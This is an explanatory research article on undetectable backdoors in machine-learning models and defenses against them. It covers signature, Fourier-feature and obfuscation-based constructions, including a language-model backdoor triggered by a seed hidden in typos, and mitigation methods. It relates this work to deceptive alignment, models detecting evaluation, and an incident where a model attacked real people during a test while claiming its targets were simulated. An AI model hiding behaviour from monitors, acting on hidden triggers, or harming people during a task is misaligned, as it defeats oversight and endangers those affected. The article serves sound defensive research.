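The company builds f* before it knows which applications it will turn into triggers. In the random-trigger game, no attacker can succeed by building f* without knowing the trigger x*. Suppose f* doesn't depend on x*, and let p be the probability that f and f* differ on a random input from D. For f* to be ε-valid, p must be at most ε, and f and f* must differ on x*. They differ on a random x* with probability p, so f* is ε-valid in at most a fraction ε of rounds, and a defender who accepts everything wins with probability at least 1 − ε/2.

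With signatures, p is usually far smaller than any realistic ε. If ordinary applications had a noticeable chance of carrying a valid signature, a forger could sample applications until one did. In a scheme with exactly one valid 512-bit signature for each message, a uniformly random input carries a valid signature with probability 1 in 2⁵¹². The attacker in the game could choose a D that favors signed inputs, but then f and f* would disagree too often.

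The chosen-trigger game allows this construction, because the company can sign an application and submit it as x*. But it works poorly against a white-box defender, who has both f* and the signed application and can run the verifier inside f* on the application, rejecting if the signature is valid. This test rarely rejects an honest classifier, which either has no verifier or almost never receives an input that passes. The defender must find the verifier in the code, which Goldwasser and colleagues say they made no effort to hide.

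Even if a defense beats this one strategy, any class that contains all the single-point indicators is still not defendable against chosen triggers, because an attacker can remove an existing exception.

A defender who can't find the verifier may still be able to use learning. Suppose the honest classifier f approves applications inside a five-dimensional box, as in the earlier example, and the company sells approvals to applicants outside it. The defender labels a million random applications with f* and draws the smallest box around the approved ones. Almost certainly none of the million has a valid signature, so the labels match those of f, and the defender's box lies inside the honest one. Any applicant who needs to buy an approval is therefore outside the defender's box too. If the company signs that applicant's application, f* approves it, and the defender flags it because it lies outside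 the box. On honest models, this test raises a false alarm on at most about one in 100,000 applications. The defender doesn't need voting, because the samples are almost never contaminated.

Christiano and colleagues say that in both of the 2022 paper's constructions, the trigger "must be extracted from the model rather than detected at runtime." The signature theorem shows that testing a classifier's outputs can't rule out a backdoor, and that searching its code for triggers can also fail. It doesn't refute the proofs that runtime detection works for learnable classes, because the defender in those proofs already has the input to be checked.

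### A backdoor hidden in random features

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction is white-box undetectable, meaning no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even given the model's full description. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, because a white-box tester can also run every black-box test. But this construction works only for certain training methods, while the signature backdoor works for any classifier.

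The main example is a method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Here x is a list of d numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of d random draws from a normal distribution, gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The company follows this method exactly, with one change:

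1. It picks a secret key k, a list of d numbers that are mostly zero.
2. It draws each gᵢ from a special distribution in which gᵢ·k is always very close to half an odd number, such as 1/2, 3/2 or −5/2.
3. It trains the weights honestly on the client's data.

To activate the backdoor, the company adds k to any input. This shifts the argument of each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The theorem assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero, because the small errors in step 2 could otherwise affect the answer.

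The special distribution, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes," is concentrated in thin, evenly spaced layers in the direction of k. In every other direction it looks like an ordinary normal distribution. Someone who knows k can see the layers at once, but finding them without k is as hard as certain lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently in the worst case. The assumption concerns lattices in general, so the recent quantum attack on structured lattices doesn't directly threaten it.

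The proof shows that any test for the backdoor could also be used to detect the pancakes. Given lists gᵢ of unknown origin, one can train a network on them and run the backdoor test on it. A working test would reveal which distribution the lists came from. The guarantee holds even if the company hands over its training data and all its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for another kind of one-layer random network, using a different hardness assumption.

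Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. A customer who compares an application before and after the company's changes can subtract one from the other to get k, then flip the classifier's answer on any application. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof is also limited to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a large pre-trained model.

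The construction fits poorly into either version of the backdoor defense game, because there is no original function f that the attacker altered and no fixed set of triggers. If inputs can be any list of d numbers, every input equals some other input plus k, so an altered application is abnormal only relative to the original application. A defender who has both applications can subtract them and check whether the difference brings every gᵢ·k close to half an odd number. The theorem doesn't settle whether a defender who has only the altered application can recognize it, because it covers only tests that receive the network and no triggering input.

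### Signatures combined with obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They noted that obfuscating the signature backdoor with iO is not enough by itself, because f* and f behave differently on signed inputs and iO's guarantee is too weak to hide that difference.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way around this. They assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, for example to protect trade secrets. An honest developer trains a network, converts it to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back to a network. The attacker does the same but adds a backdoor before obfuscating the circuit.

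The backdoor activates only if the input contains both a valid signature, as before, and a seed that generates a string r stored in the circuit. To make r, the attacker picks a random secret seed s and expands it to twice its length with a pseudorandom generator, the same tool that makes punctured keys possible.

The proof replaces the backdoored circuit with an honest one in two steps:

1. Replace r with a truly random string of the same length. No efficient test notices, because the generator's output looks random.
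2. Remove the backdoor. If seeds have 128 bits, there are at most 2¹²⁸ strings that the generator can produce, out of 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length. A random r therefore almost certainly has no seed, and the backdoor can never open. The circuit now behaves exactly like the honest one, so iO hides the difference between them.

The seed makes the backdoor undetectable, but with the seed alone, anyone who saw one trigger could copy the seed into other inputs. The signature prevents this, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

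Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models, whose prompts have no low-order digits to alter. They assume there is a way to hide a secret message in ordinary text, for instance in a pattern of typing errors. The hidden message contains the seed, which switches the model from honest to malicious behavior. This version has no signature check and is replicable.

The result covers any training method, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits and are therefore less natural than the networks in Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction.

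### What a defender can do with a triggering input

The undetectability theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues applies to a defender who has the complete obfuscated model but no triggering input. For classifiers, they also proved that someone who has seen triggers can't use them to make new ones. Neither result implies that a defender who has a trigger will fail to recognize it.

The proof of undetectability doesn't extend to that defender, because the triggering input contains the seed s. The first step of the proof works only while s stays secret. Anyone who has s can run the model on the triggering input before and after r is replaced, and the answers will differ.

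A runtime defender with only black-box access can also exploit a weakness in the published classifier backdoor. The seed and signature sit in the low-order digits of the input. The theorem assumes that tiny changes to the honest network's input change its output only slightly. If the defender alters the last digits of a triggering input, the signature becomes invalid and the output changes from the attacker's chosen value back to roughly the honest one. When those values are far apart, the large change reveals the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that adding noise to inputs would defeat their attack, but they expect that modified attacks could get past such fixes.

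The obfuscation theorem of Christiano and colleagues covers a defender who holds the trigger. Their trigger is an ordinary random input that contains no secret, so seeing it reveals nothing by itself. But the attacker must know the trigger before building f* and can't make new ones later, so neither theorem implies the other.

The table compares these results with those from earlier sections. "Key holder" means that someone with the backdoor key can make triggers after delivering the model.

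| Class or backdoor | Who picks the trigger | What the defender sees | Defender's computing time | Who wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension far below 1/ε | Random draw | Full model and the input | Unlimited | Defender | Christiano and colleagues |
| Efficiently PAC learnable classes | Random draw | Full model and the input | Polynomial | Defender, if ε is small enough | Christiano and colleagues |
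| Small decision trees, uniform D | Random draw | Full model and the input | One evaluation of the tree | Defender, if ε is small enough | Christiano and colleagues |
| Polynomial-size circuits | Random draw | Full model and the input | Polynomial | Attacker, if iO and one-way functions exist | Christiano and colleagues |
| Single-point indicators | Attacker | Full model and the input | Unlimited | Attacker, if ε is at least 2/2ⁿ | Christiano and colleagues |
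| Star number far below 1/ε | Attacker | Full model and the input | Unlimited | Defender | Follows from a bound by Hanneke and Yang |
| Correct answers close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a shallow decision tree | Attacker | Model's outputs, sometimes with trusted examples | Polynomial | Defender, by replacing answers instead of detecting triggers | Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 |
| Signature backdoor | Key holder | Model's outputs only | Polynomial | Attacker | Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 |
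| Signature backdoor | Key holder | Full model and the triggering input | Polynomial | Defender, by running the verifier | Follows from the construction |
| Random Fourier features | Key holder | Full model, no triggering input | Polynomial | Attacker, if lattice problems are hard | Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 |
| Signatures with obfuscation | Key holder | Full model, no triggering input | Polynomial | Attacker, if iO and one-way functions exist | Kalavasis and colleagues |
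| Networks with a random compressing first layer | Key holder | Full model, no triggering input | Unlimited | Attacker, up to a small statistical error | Bogdanov and colleagues |

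## Can a defender win when the attacker does choose the input?

A defender can win on some kinds of problem if they know something about how the correct answers behave and will accept a safe answer without learning whether the input contains a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls this mitigation and compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to detect them and is harmless if there are none.

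Their setting reverses the roles of the random-trigger game. Nature fixes D and the correct labels, and the attacker picks x*. The attacker also supplies the suspect model, f′, which can be any function that is accurate enough on average. Goldwasser and colleagues list five differences between the two settings:

| | Random-trigger game | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Match some function in the class exactly | May be noisy |
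| Who chooses | Attacker picks D and the labels, a random draw picks x* | Nature fixes D and the labels, the attacker picks x* |
| Trusted labeled examples | None | Some of the methods use them |
| Access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
| Goal | Work out what the original function returns on x* | Give essentially the answer of a benign "canonical" model |

They consider the last difference perhaps the most important. With one-bit outputs, a defender who correctly rejects f* on x* also learns f(x*), since it must be the other bit. Detection therefore amounts to recovering f(x*), and the attack with indicator functions shows that this can be impossible when the attacker picks x*.

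### Random self-reduction

The method comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. It is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y reliably, pick a random number u and compute

P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

The two u's cancel. For example, to add 595 and 1,431 modulo 10,000 with u = 7,000, the program computes 7,595 and 4,431, then adds them to get 2,026. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer almost always gives the correct sum, even if P is wrong when given 595 + 1,431 directly. This technique, called random self-reduction, replaces a computation on one particular input with computations on random inputs.

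The example works only because the errors are scattered at random. An attacker who wanted to spoil sums involving 595 could make P return one too many whenever it adds something to 595. This affects one input in 20,000, but nearly every repetition now gives 2,027. Although u is random, the first step still contains 595, so the attacker knows where to put the errors. To be safe against a chosen x*, the defender must make each query look like a random input, whatever x* is.

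Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture by one of the 2024 paper's four authors, describes a case where this works perfectly. Let the inputs be lists of remainders modulo a large prime number, and let the correct answer f be a linear function of the list. The defender draws a random list b and asks the model about x* + b and x* + 2b. Because the arithmetic wraps around, each of these is a uniformly random list, whatever x* is. Linearity gives

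f(x*) = 2·f(x* + b) − f(x* + 2b).

The attacker can't prepare for b, so if the model is wrong on at most a sixth of all inputs, both answers are right at least two thirds of the time. A majority over many draws of b therefore almost certainly gives f(x*), even if the attacker prepared for x*.

### Nearly linear functions

The problem is harder with ordinary numbers because they don't wrap around. Suppose each input is a list of n numbers, and D is uniform over a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The correct labels are close to a linear function h, such as a credit score that adds up weighted features.

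Simply drawing a random input u and adding the model's answers on u and x* − u fails because the distribution of x* − u depends on x*. For example, if x* has an income of $30,000 and u has an income of $50,000, then x* − u has an income of −$20,000. Accuracy tests don't cover such inputs, so the attacker can make the model give any answers on them without lowering its measured accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead use "correlated sampling" to find two points that lie on a line with x*:

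1. Draw a point p uniformly from the region.
2. Draw a line from x* through p to the edge of the region, and call its length t.
3. Draw a random number v between 0 and 1, and let q be the point on this line at distance t·v^(1/n) from x*.
4. Ask the model for its answers on p and q, fit a straight line through them, and read off its value at x*.

Picking q uniformly along the line would be simpler, but it would put too many points near x*. Suppose the region is a 20-dimensional ball and the attacker picks its center as x*. The inner half of each line lies in a smaller ball with less than a millionth of the volume. The attacker could corrupt that small ball without visible loss of accuracy and spoil half the answers on q. The formula in step 3 corrects for this, so q falls near x* only as often as a uniformly random point would.

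As a result, p and q each have the uniform distribution, even though together they determine x*. If the model is correct on 99% of inputs, it is correct on both points at least 98% of the time. This is true for every x*, including one the attacker picked before building the model.

This approach loses precision. In high dimensions, most of a region's volume is near its edge, so p and q both tend to lie near the far end of the line, separated by only about 1/n of its length. Extending a line through two such close points back to x* multiplies any error in the answers by a factor of order n. The mitigator discards pairs that are too close together, which leaves at least an eighth of them on average, and takes the median of the remaining estimates so that a minority of badly corrupted ones doesn't matter.

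The theorem assumes that the model and h are each within δ/(20n) of the correct labels on at least 99% of inputs. For every x*, the mitigator's answer is then within δ of h(x*), except with probability at most 4e^(−s), where s is a number the defender picks. This takes 320s pairs of points. With s = 16, the defender makes at most 10,240 queries and fails less than one time in a million. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labeled examples. The number of labeled examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch grows at least in proportion to n.

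For a credit score with 50 features, 20n is 1,000. If the company's model is nearly always within 0.01 points of the correct score, the bank gets an answer within 10 points for any applicant. So the model has to be far more precise than the answers the bank needs. The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, which is unlikely to be true of real applications.

### Errors the attacker still controls

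The attacker can decide exactly where the answer falls within the margin of ±δ. If the bank approves every score above a cut-off, the company could still sell approvals to applicants who score just below it.

The defender can limit this by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding it to a coarse grid. With a grid spacing of 10δ, the attacker can affect the rounded answer at most about 10% of the time, but the error can rise to 11δ.

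Goldwasser and colleagues also give a mitigator whose average answer equals h(x*) for every x*, assuming that the noise in the correct labels is symmetric and independent of the input. The defender compares the model with trusted labeled examples to estimate any systematic error the attacker added, then subtracts it. The attacker can still increase the spread of the answers but can't shift their average. For large n, the error grows by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n, and the defender needs about √n·ln n labeled examples. This improvement is only theoretical for now, because the proof's bound on the failure probability doesn't fall below 100% until the defender has more than 10¹⁷ examples.

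The line method extends to polynomials of degree d. The defender draws d + 1 points on a line through x*, each uniformly distributed, and fits a curve of degree d through the model's answers. The number of queries grows only in proportion to d, but the errors grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, where n is the number of variables. For a quadratic function of ten variables, this factor is about 41 million.

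### Where the randomness comes from

A defender who combines learning with voting also uses the suspect model to label random inputs, but an attacker who chooses x* can pick an input where generalizing from those examples fails.

An attacker cannot hide a backdoor this way in a linear function, because the function's values at two points on a line determine its value everywhere else on that line. The defender can therefore compute the value at any x* from the values at random inputs. The protection now comes from random queries rather than a random trigger, and the defender chooses those queries after the attacker has committed to a model.

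This works only because the attacker can't choose the correct labels. In the chosen-trigger game, the attacker also picks the original function and can give it an exception at x*, which no number of random queries elsewhere would reveal.

### Fourier-heavy functions

For functions of n bits with a uniform D, Goldwasser and colleagues give a "global" mitigator, which produces a whole clean model instead of answering one input at a time. With bits written as +1 and −1, every function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the bits. A function is Fourier-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least some minimum size τ. If the correct labels are close to such a function and the suspect model is accurate enough, each of the model's weights is within τ/3 of that function's. The defender can therefore find which parities have nonzero weights in the function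 by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. The defender then estimates those weights from trusted examples instead of taking them from the model. Except with negligible probability, every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of parities, so the attacker has no influence on the result. The method covers decision trees of depth log n and runs in polynomial time if the model's error rate is below a small multiple of 1/n². Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn all such functions from random examples alone.

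### Safe answers and correct answers

The canonical model could be the one the bank would have got by training honestly. A mitigator is secure if it gives essentially the same answers as that model, whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest number of labeled examples, and so only has to assume that the correct labels belong to the right family, such as nearly linear functions.

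But the canonical answer doesn't have to equal f(x*). In the linear case it is h(x*), and the correct labels may be far from h on up to 1% of inputs. If x* is one of those inputs, the mitigator replaces a correct exception with the general rule's answer.

Suppose D is uniform over 20-bit strings and the correct label is a single-point indicator, which is 1 on one input and 0 on all others. A mitigator that always outputs 0 is wrong on one input in 1,048,576. It doesn't use the suspect model, so no attacker can influence it, and it satisfies the definition of security perfectly. But if the company has changed the classifier to output 0 on the exceptional input, the mitigator gives the same wrong answer.

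Mitigation isn't required to detect this deletion, because its answer doesn't have to match the original function's. This is fine if the exception was an accident, like the rule about loan amounts ending in 417. But if the exception was there to stop one known fraudster, the bank loses it without warning. The disagreement-region rule has the opposite weakness, because for indicator functions it would flag every application.

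### Randomized smoothing

Another way to protect a model without detecting the backdoor is randomized smoothing. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and averages the answers. In the 2022 paper that introduced the signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues proved two things about this method for models with outputs between −1 and 1. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each of the n input numbers:

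- **Stability.** For any two inputs, the smoothed answers differ by at most about 3.84/σ times the distance between the inputs. This holds for every model, however the attacker built it.
- **Accuracy.** If D is uniform over some region and the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√n to the model's average error.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n. About 106,000 are enough to compute the smoothed answer to within 0.01 at least 99% of the time.

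Stability protects the bank against a company that sells small changes to applications. If a change moves the application by less than σ/16, the smoothed answer moves by less than 0.25. But the bank has to know how large the changes can be. A company that knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let their signature backdoor survive noise much smaller than the change it makes. The bank can respond by raising σ, but this also blurs the model's answers on unchanged applications.

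Vafa presents a sharper guarantee for classifiers with two possible answers, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If 99% of the noisy copies of an input get the same answer, the smoothed classifier gives that answer for every point within 2.33σ of the input.

Neither guarantee implies that the answer is right. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker can make a particular x* get the wrong answer by corrupting the model's answers on the whole neighborhood around it. In high dimensions, this neighborhood can be such a small part of the input space that the model's measured accuracy barely changes. All the noisy copies of x* then get the attacker's answer, and so does x*. The company could use this to get one favored applicant approved, even if that applicant changes nothing on the form.

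Smoothing fails here because all its queries are close to x*, where the attacker expects them, whereas correlated sampling spreads its queries over the whole region. The advantage of smoothing is that its stability guarantee needs no assumption about the correct labels, so a defender can try it on any model and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

### Limits on mitigation

A defender with enough labeled examples can always discard the suspect model and train a new one. Mitigation is therefore worthwhile only when it takes fewer resources than retraining, and the 2024 paper shows that it often doesn't.

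If a method has to work for every distribution D, a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 implies that querying even a perfectly honest model gives it no real advantage over random labeled examples. This is because a learner can draw a large sample and treat it as the whole distribution. It then knows the label of every input in that distribution and can answer any query itself. The argument fails if the method relies on D being uniform over the full input space, because a finite sample is not uniform over that space. The mitigators above all rely on such an assumption.

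Structure in the labels is just as necessary. If the correct labels are completely random, the answer on one input gives no information about the answer on any other. A mitigator can then do no better than keep a table of the answers it has seen and guess the rest, and someone with a similar number of random examples could build an equally good table. Christiano and colleagues' obfuscation theorem leads to a similar conclusion for defenders with white-box access, but this argument is simpler and doesn't rely on cryptography.

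If the true function is a polynomial and the defender can only query the suspect model, a large growth in error is unavoidable when estimating the true function's value at x*. Consider two functions on the unit ball in 10,000 dimensions. One is 0 everywhere, and the other is (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the center. They differ by less than 0.0001 on all but one input in 10²¹, because almost all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, but they differ by 1 at the center. A model that always outputs 0 fits both closely. If the attacker picks the center as x*, the defender sees the same model in both cases, so the defender's estimate must be off by at least ½ in one of them. That is 5,000 times the model's typical error. In general, for polynomials in n dimensions, the error grows by a factor of at least n raised to a power proportional to the degree.

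### Work since 2024

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that even a defender with unlimited computing time can barely detect, which strengthens the case for defending without detecting. Kaneko treats mitigation as a separate problem from recovering the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Mitigation requires structure in the correct answers but no examples of triggers.

In the April 2026 lecture, Vafa also discusses making the developer prove cryptographically that it trained the model honestly, using random numbers supplied by an honest party. This would block backdoors that enter through the random numbers used in training, but it wouldn't stop poisoned data. Such proofs also still require far too much computation for large models.

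Vafa lists several open problems for mitigation, including what mathematical structure it requires, how well it would work in practice, and whether it can be combined with smoothing. For language models, it is also unknown whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense. If it were, a defender could work out the right response to a suspicious prompt from the model's responses to random prompts.

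## How well does a random trigger model an AI system that hides its behavior?

Christiano and colleagues designed the game as a simplified model of an AI system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people like, improves its average behavior in training, but ARC points out that such methods guarantee little about its behavior elsewhere. A model with its own goals could perform well while it detects signs of training and stop cooperating once they disappear. Hubinger and colleagues named this possibility "deceptive alignment" in 2019.

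*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test that didn't convincingly imitate 2032 would find nothing wrong with the model.

Each part of the game has a counterpart:

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | The inputs the model receives in training |
| Original function f | A fully cooperative model |
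| Backdoored function f* | The deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x* | An input on which that model stops cooperating |
| Attacker | The training process |
| Defender | Whoever monitors the model in use |

In reality, the deceptive model comes from ordinary training rather than from an attacker, so treating training as an adversary is a worst-case assumption. ARC notes that an adversary with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

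Training keeps ε small because a deceptive model that often answered differently from the cooperative one would misbehave during training, and training would remove the behavior. ARC assumes that training sets grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which is similar to the VC dimension, and concludes that ε is probably small compared with 1/VC(F). If so, the main theorem implies that a defense exists.

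The constants are less encouraging. Suppose a network has d parameters and a VC dimension of d, and is trained on k examples per parameter. A deviation that appears about once in training has ε ≈ 1/(kd), so learning plus voting loses with probability at most 15/k. With 20 examples per parameter, this bound is 75%, which is worse than guessing. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of winning takes 1,500 examples per parameter. ARC acknowledges that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, but notes that the defense uses learning, so it does better than the bounds wherever learning does.

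### The model's reasoning picks the trigger

The formal defense results assume that the trigger x* is drawn at random from D. A deceptively aligned model would instead stop cooperating on inputs that it identified, through its own reasoning, as evidence that training was over. Christiano and colleagues call this difference the flaw in their analogy and suspect that their own defenses exploit it.

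Suppose a defender applies learning plus voting to the 2032 model. The model answers ordinary inputs cooperatively, and the defender trains new models on those answers. Whether the new models would also cooperate in 2032 depends on how they generalize. If this kind of training produced a deceptive model once, it may do so again. The new models' votes would then match the suspect answer, and the defender would accept it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it bounds wrong predictions only on average over D, which gives inputs from 2032 almost no weight.

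Other defenses regularize the suspect function by replacing it with a more "normal" one nearby. ARC worries that many regularizers may favor deceptive alignment. Reasoning from goals to actions is a very general strategy, so a regularizer that favors general strategies could lead back to a deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues think the Boltzmann defense, which samples functions close to the suspect one, has a similar problem but is more promising.

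The game also draws the clean input from D, which makes the defender's job easier than it would be in practice. A defender who rejected every input from 2032 would almost never raise a false alarm in the game, because honest functions almost never receive such inputs, but would reject everything once 2032 arrived.

Current models notice when they are being tested. In Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

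A model's reasoning about whether it is in a test can also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people during a test of its hacking skills. When they recreated the test, the model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. These findings show that the models draw a distinction between tests and real use, which deceptive alignment requires, but not that they are deceptively aligned.

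### The case for the game

Runtime detection suits this problem because a developer can run a monitor alongside a deployed model to check each input as it arrives, without first determining whether the model is deceptive. The developer can also modify the model after training, which corresponds to a defender who moves last.

Letting the attacker choose f and D freely is a conservative assumption. Training wouldn't select a cooperative model for making the defender's job difficult, but nobody knows enough about such a model's internals to assume much about them. If f came from a known distribution instead, the Boltzmann defense would only have to be accurate on average over that distribution, and Christiano and colleagues derive a separate guarantee for this case.

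This caution strengthens the positive results but weakens the negative ones. The obfuscation theorem needs an f that computes a pseudorandom function, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one. The caution also doesn't make up for assuming a random trigger. Learning plus voting works for every f and D when the trigger is random, but the loan company could still defeat it by choosing an applicant just under the limit.

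### Defenses that read the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about "mechanistic" defenses, which examine how a function computes its answer on the given input. Their example is the decision-tree defense, which rejects an input if it reaches a leaf that is too deep. This defense runs the tree only on that input, so it doesn't depend on x* resembling a sample.

The proof for decision trees uses the random trigger only to show that x* probably reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree. The proof would work equally well with any other reason to believe that the original function treats x* as an ordinary input. Deceptive alignment may provide such a reason, because a fully cooperative model doesn't need to check whether it is in training, so an input that reveals the end of training needn't be special to it. The extra logic would then be in f*, where the defender can look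 for it, and the strategy of hiding an exception in f and deleting it later wouldn't apply.

Christiano and colleagues expect a defense to transfer well if it can detect the mechanism a model uses to infer that it is in training. They suggest exploiting a difference in when this mechanism is active: it is active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs. But a model could run the same check on every input and get an unusual result only on triggers. The defender would then have to recognize a rare result from a mechanism that is always active.

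Thomas Read's formula, which defeats a gate-by-gate check, shows how well a rare result can hide. It computes a running value v from the input bits x₁ to x₂₀:

v₁ = x₁

vₖ = (vₖ₋₁ OR (x₂₀ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ, for k = 2, …, 19.

The output is v₁₉. The last bit, x₂₀, determines what the formula does:

- If x₂₀ is 1, each step simplifies to vₖ = xₖ. The running value copies the current bit, and the output is x₁₉, which is what the original function returns.
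- If x₂₀ is 0, each step simplifies to vₖ = vₖ₋₁ AND xₖ. The running value stays at 1 only while every bit so far is 1. The output is therefore 1 on a single input, nineteen 1s followed by a 0, where the original function returns 0.

On the trigger, every OR gate receives a 1 from the running value and a 0 from the other side. But each OR gate also receives this combination on at least one in eight random inputs, for example when x₂₀ is 1, the previous bit is 1 and the current bit is 0. The same is true of every other gate and combination, so no gate receives an unusual combination on the trigger.

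The defender can see the rare event only by comparing values from different parts of the formula. An output of 1 together with x₂₀ = 0 occurs on one input in 1,048,576. Checking pairs of values that never meet at a gate would catch this example, but an attacker who expected that check could look for a formula that passes it too. Christiano and colleagues say the field lacks examples of mechanistic defenses.

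ARC calls the broader goal mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an input when a model's answer looks good for an unusual reason. This definition doesn't involve random triggers. But an ARC researcher writes in a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner."

### Four other ways to restrict the attacker

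ARC suggests four restrictions for researchers to study as possible replacements for the random draw. Some would help much more than others.

One option is to require that the original function f be learned from a dataset. The attacker then couldn't plant an exception in f just to remove it later. But training may also produce exceptions, and an attacker who can inspect f before choosing the trigger can remove one. In the indicator example, a randomly drawn f protected the defender only when the attacker had to choose the trigger without seeing f.

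If the attacker may also alter part of the dataset, the problem becomes data poisoning, which researchers have studied extensively. Balcan and colleagues' learner even handles a test input that the attacker chose, though it must sometimes decline to answer. Christiano and colleagues also cite work that changes the weights of an already trained network, sometimes by hand. This work is closer to the proposed game but is mainly experimental.

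ARC also suggests letting the attacker choose any trigger that meets a formal condition, provided that checking the condition takes a lot of computation. This resembles the case of a model that needs careful reasoning to decide whether training is over. Triggers then have a property that ordinary inputs can lack, which breaks the symmetry between the two for a defender with enough computing time to check the condition, but may not help a fast defender.

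For example, suppose a pseudorandom generator expands 64-bit seeds into 128-bit strings, and a trigger must be one of its outputs. At most one string in 2⁶⁴ qualifies, so a defender who could try every seed would reject those strings and almost never be wrong. But the attacker can pick two qualifying strings, a and b, and reuse the earlier construction with f = 1_a, f* = 1_b and x* = a. An efficient defender can't tell a from a random string, so does only negligibly better than guessing. There appears to be no published analysis of this version of the game. Signature backdoors are related, but anyone with the verification key can check their triggers efficiently.

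Limiting the attacker's computing time would do little by itself to help the defender. The indicator-function trick only requires picking two strings, and the obfuscation attack runs in polynomial time. Cryptographic work on backdoors, including the 2022 constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, already assumes efficient attackers. A limit could matter if the function class made suitable pairs hard to find, for instance if both functions had to come from a training run of fixed length. Nobody seems to have worked out such a version.

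The remaining proposal is to show the defender the attacker's computation, which corresponds to watching a model during training. In the obfuscation attack, this would reveal the secret key, and the defender could use it to win every round. A complete record would make the game trivial, because it would contain f. Real training has no counterpart to f, because it produces the deceptive model directly and the cooperative model never exists. A useful version of the game would have to withhold f but reveal how the attacker built the function that the defender receives.

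ARC has pursued this proposal furthest. In its 2024 talk on the backdoor paper, ARC recommended looking at the training data and at the model during training to see when a backdoor enters. In the later post, ARC treats this as its answer to obfuscation, reasoning that if nobody can recover a mechanism from the finished weights, a monitor has to record it as it forms during training.

### Estimating rare catastrophes

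ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a plan to estimate how often a model does something catastrophic, instead of detecting triggers. A separate catastrophe detector judges the model's outputs. The developer searches for a distribution of inputs on which catastrophes are as frequent as possible, while training the model to make them rare on that distribution. Counting catastrophes in random samples is too slow for this, so ARC wants to estimate their probability from the model's structure.

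For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is one in 10¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find the catastrophe. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply the three estimates, using about three million runs.

ARC calls such methods mechanistic because they never rely on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a rough analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all of 100 random n-bit inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. ARC's estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it had checked, unless someone gave it a structural reason to expect more 1s. Learning plus voting relies on the assumption that ARC wants to avoid, since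 it infers the answer on x* from answers on other inputs.

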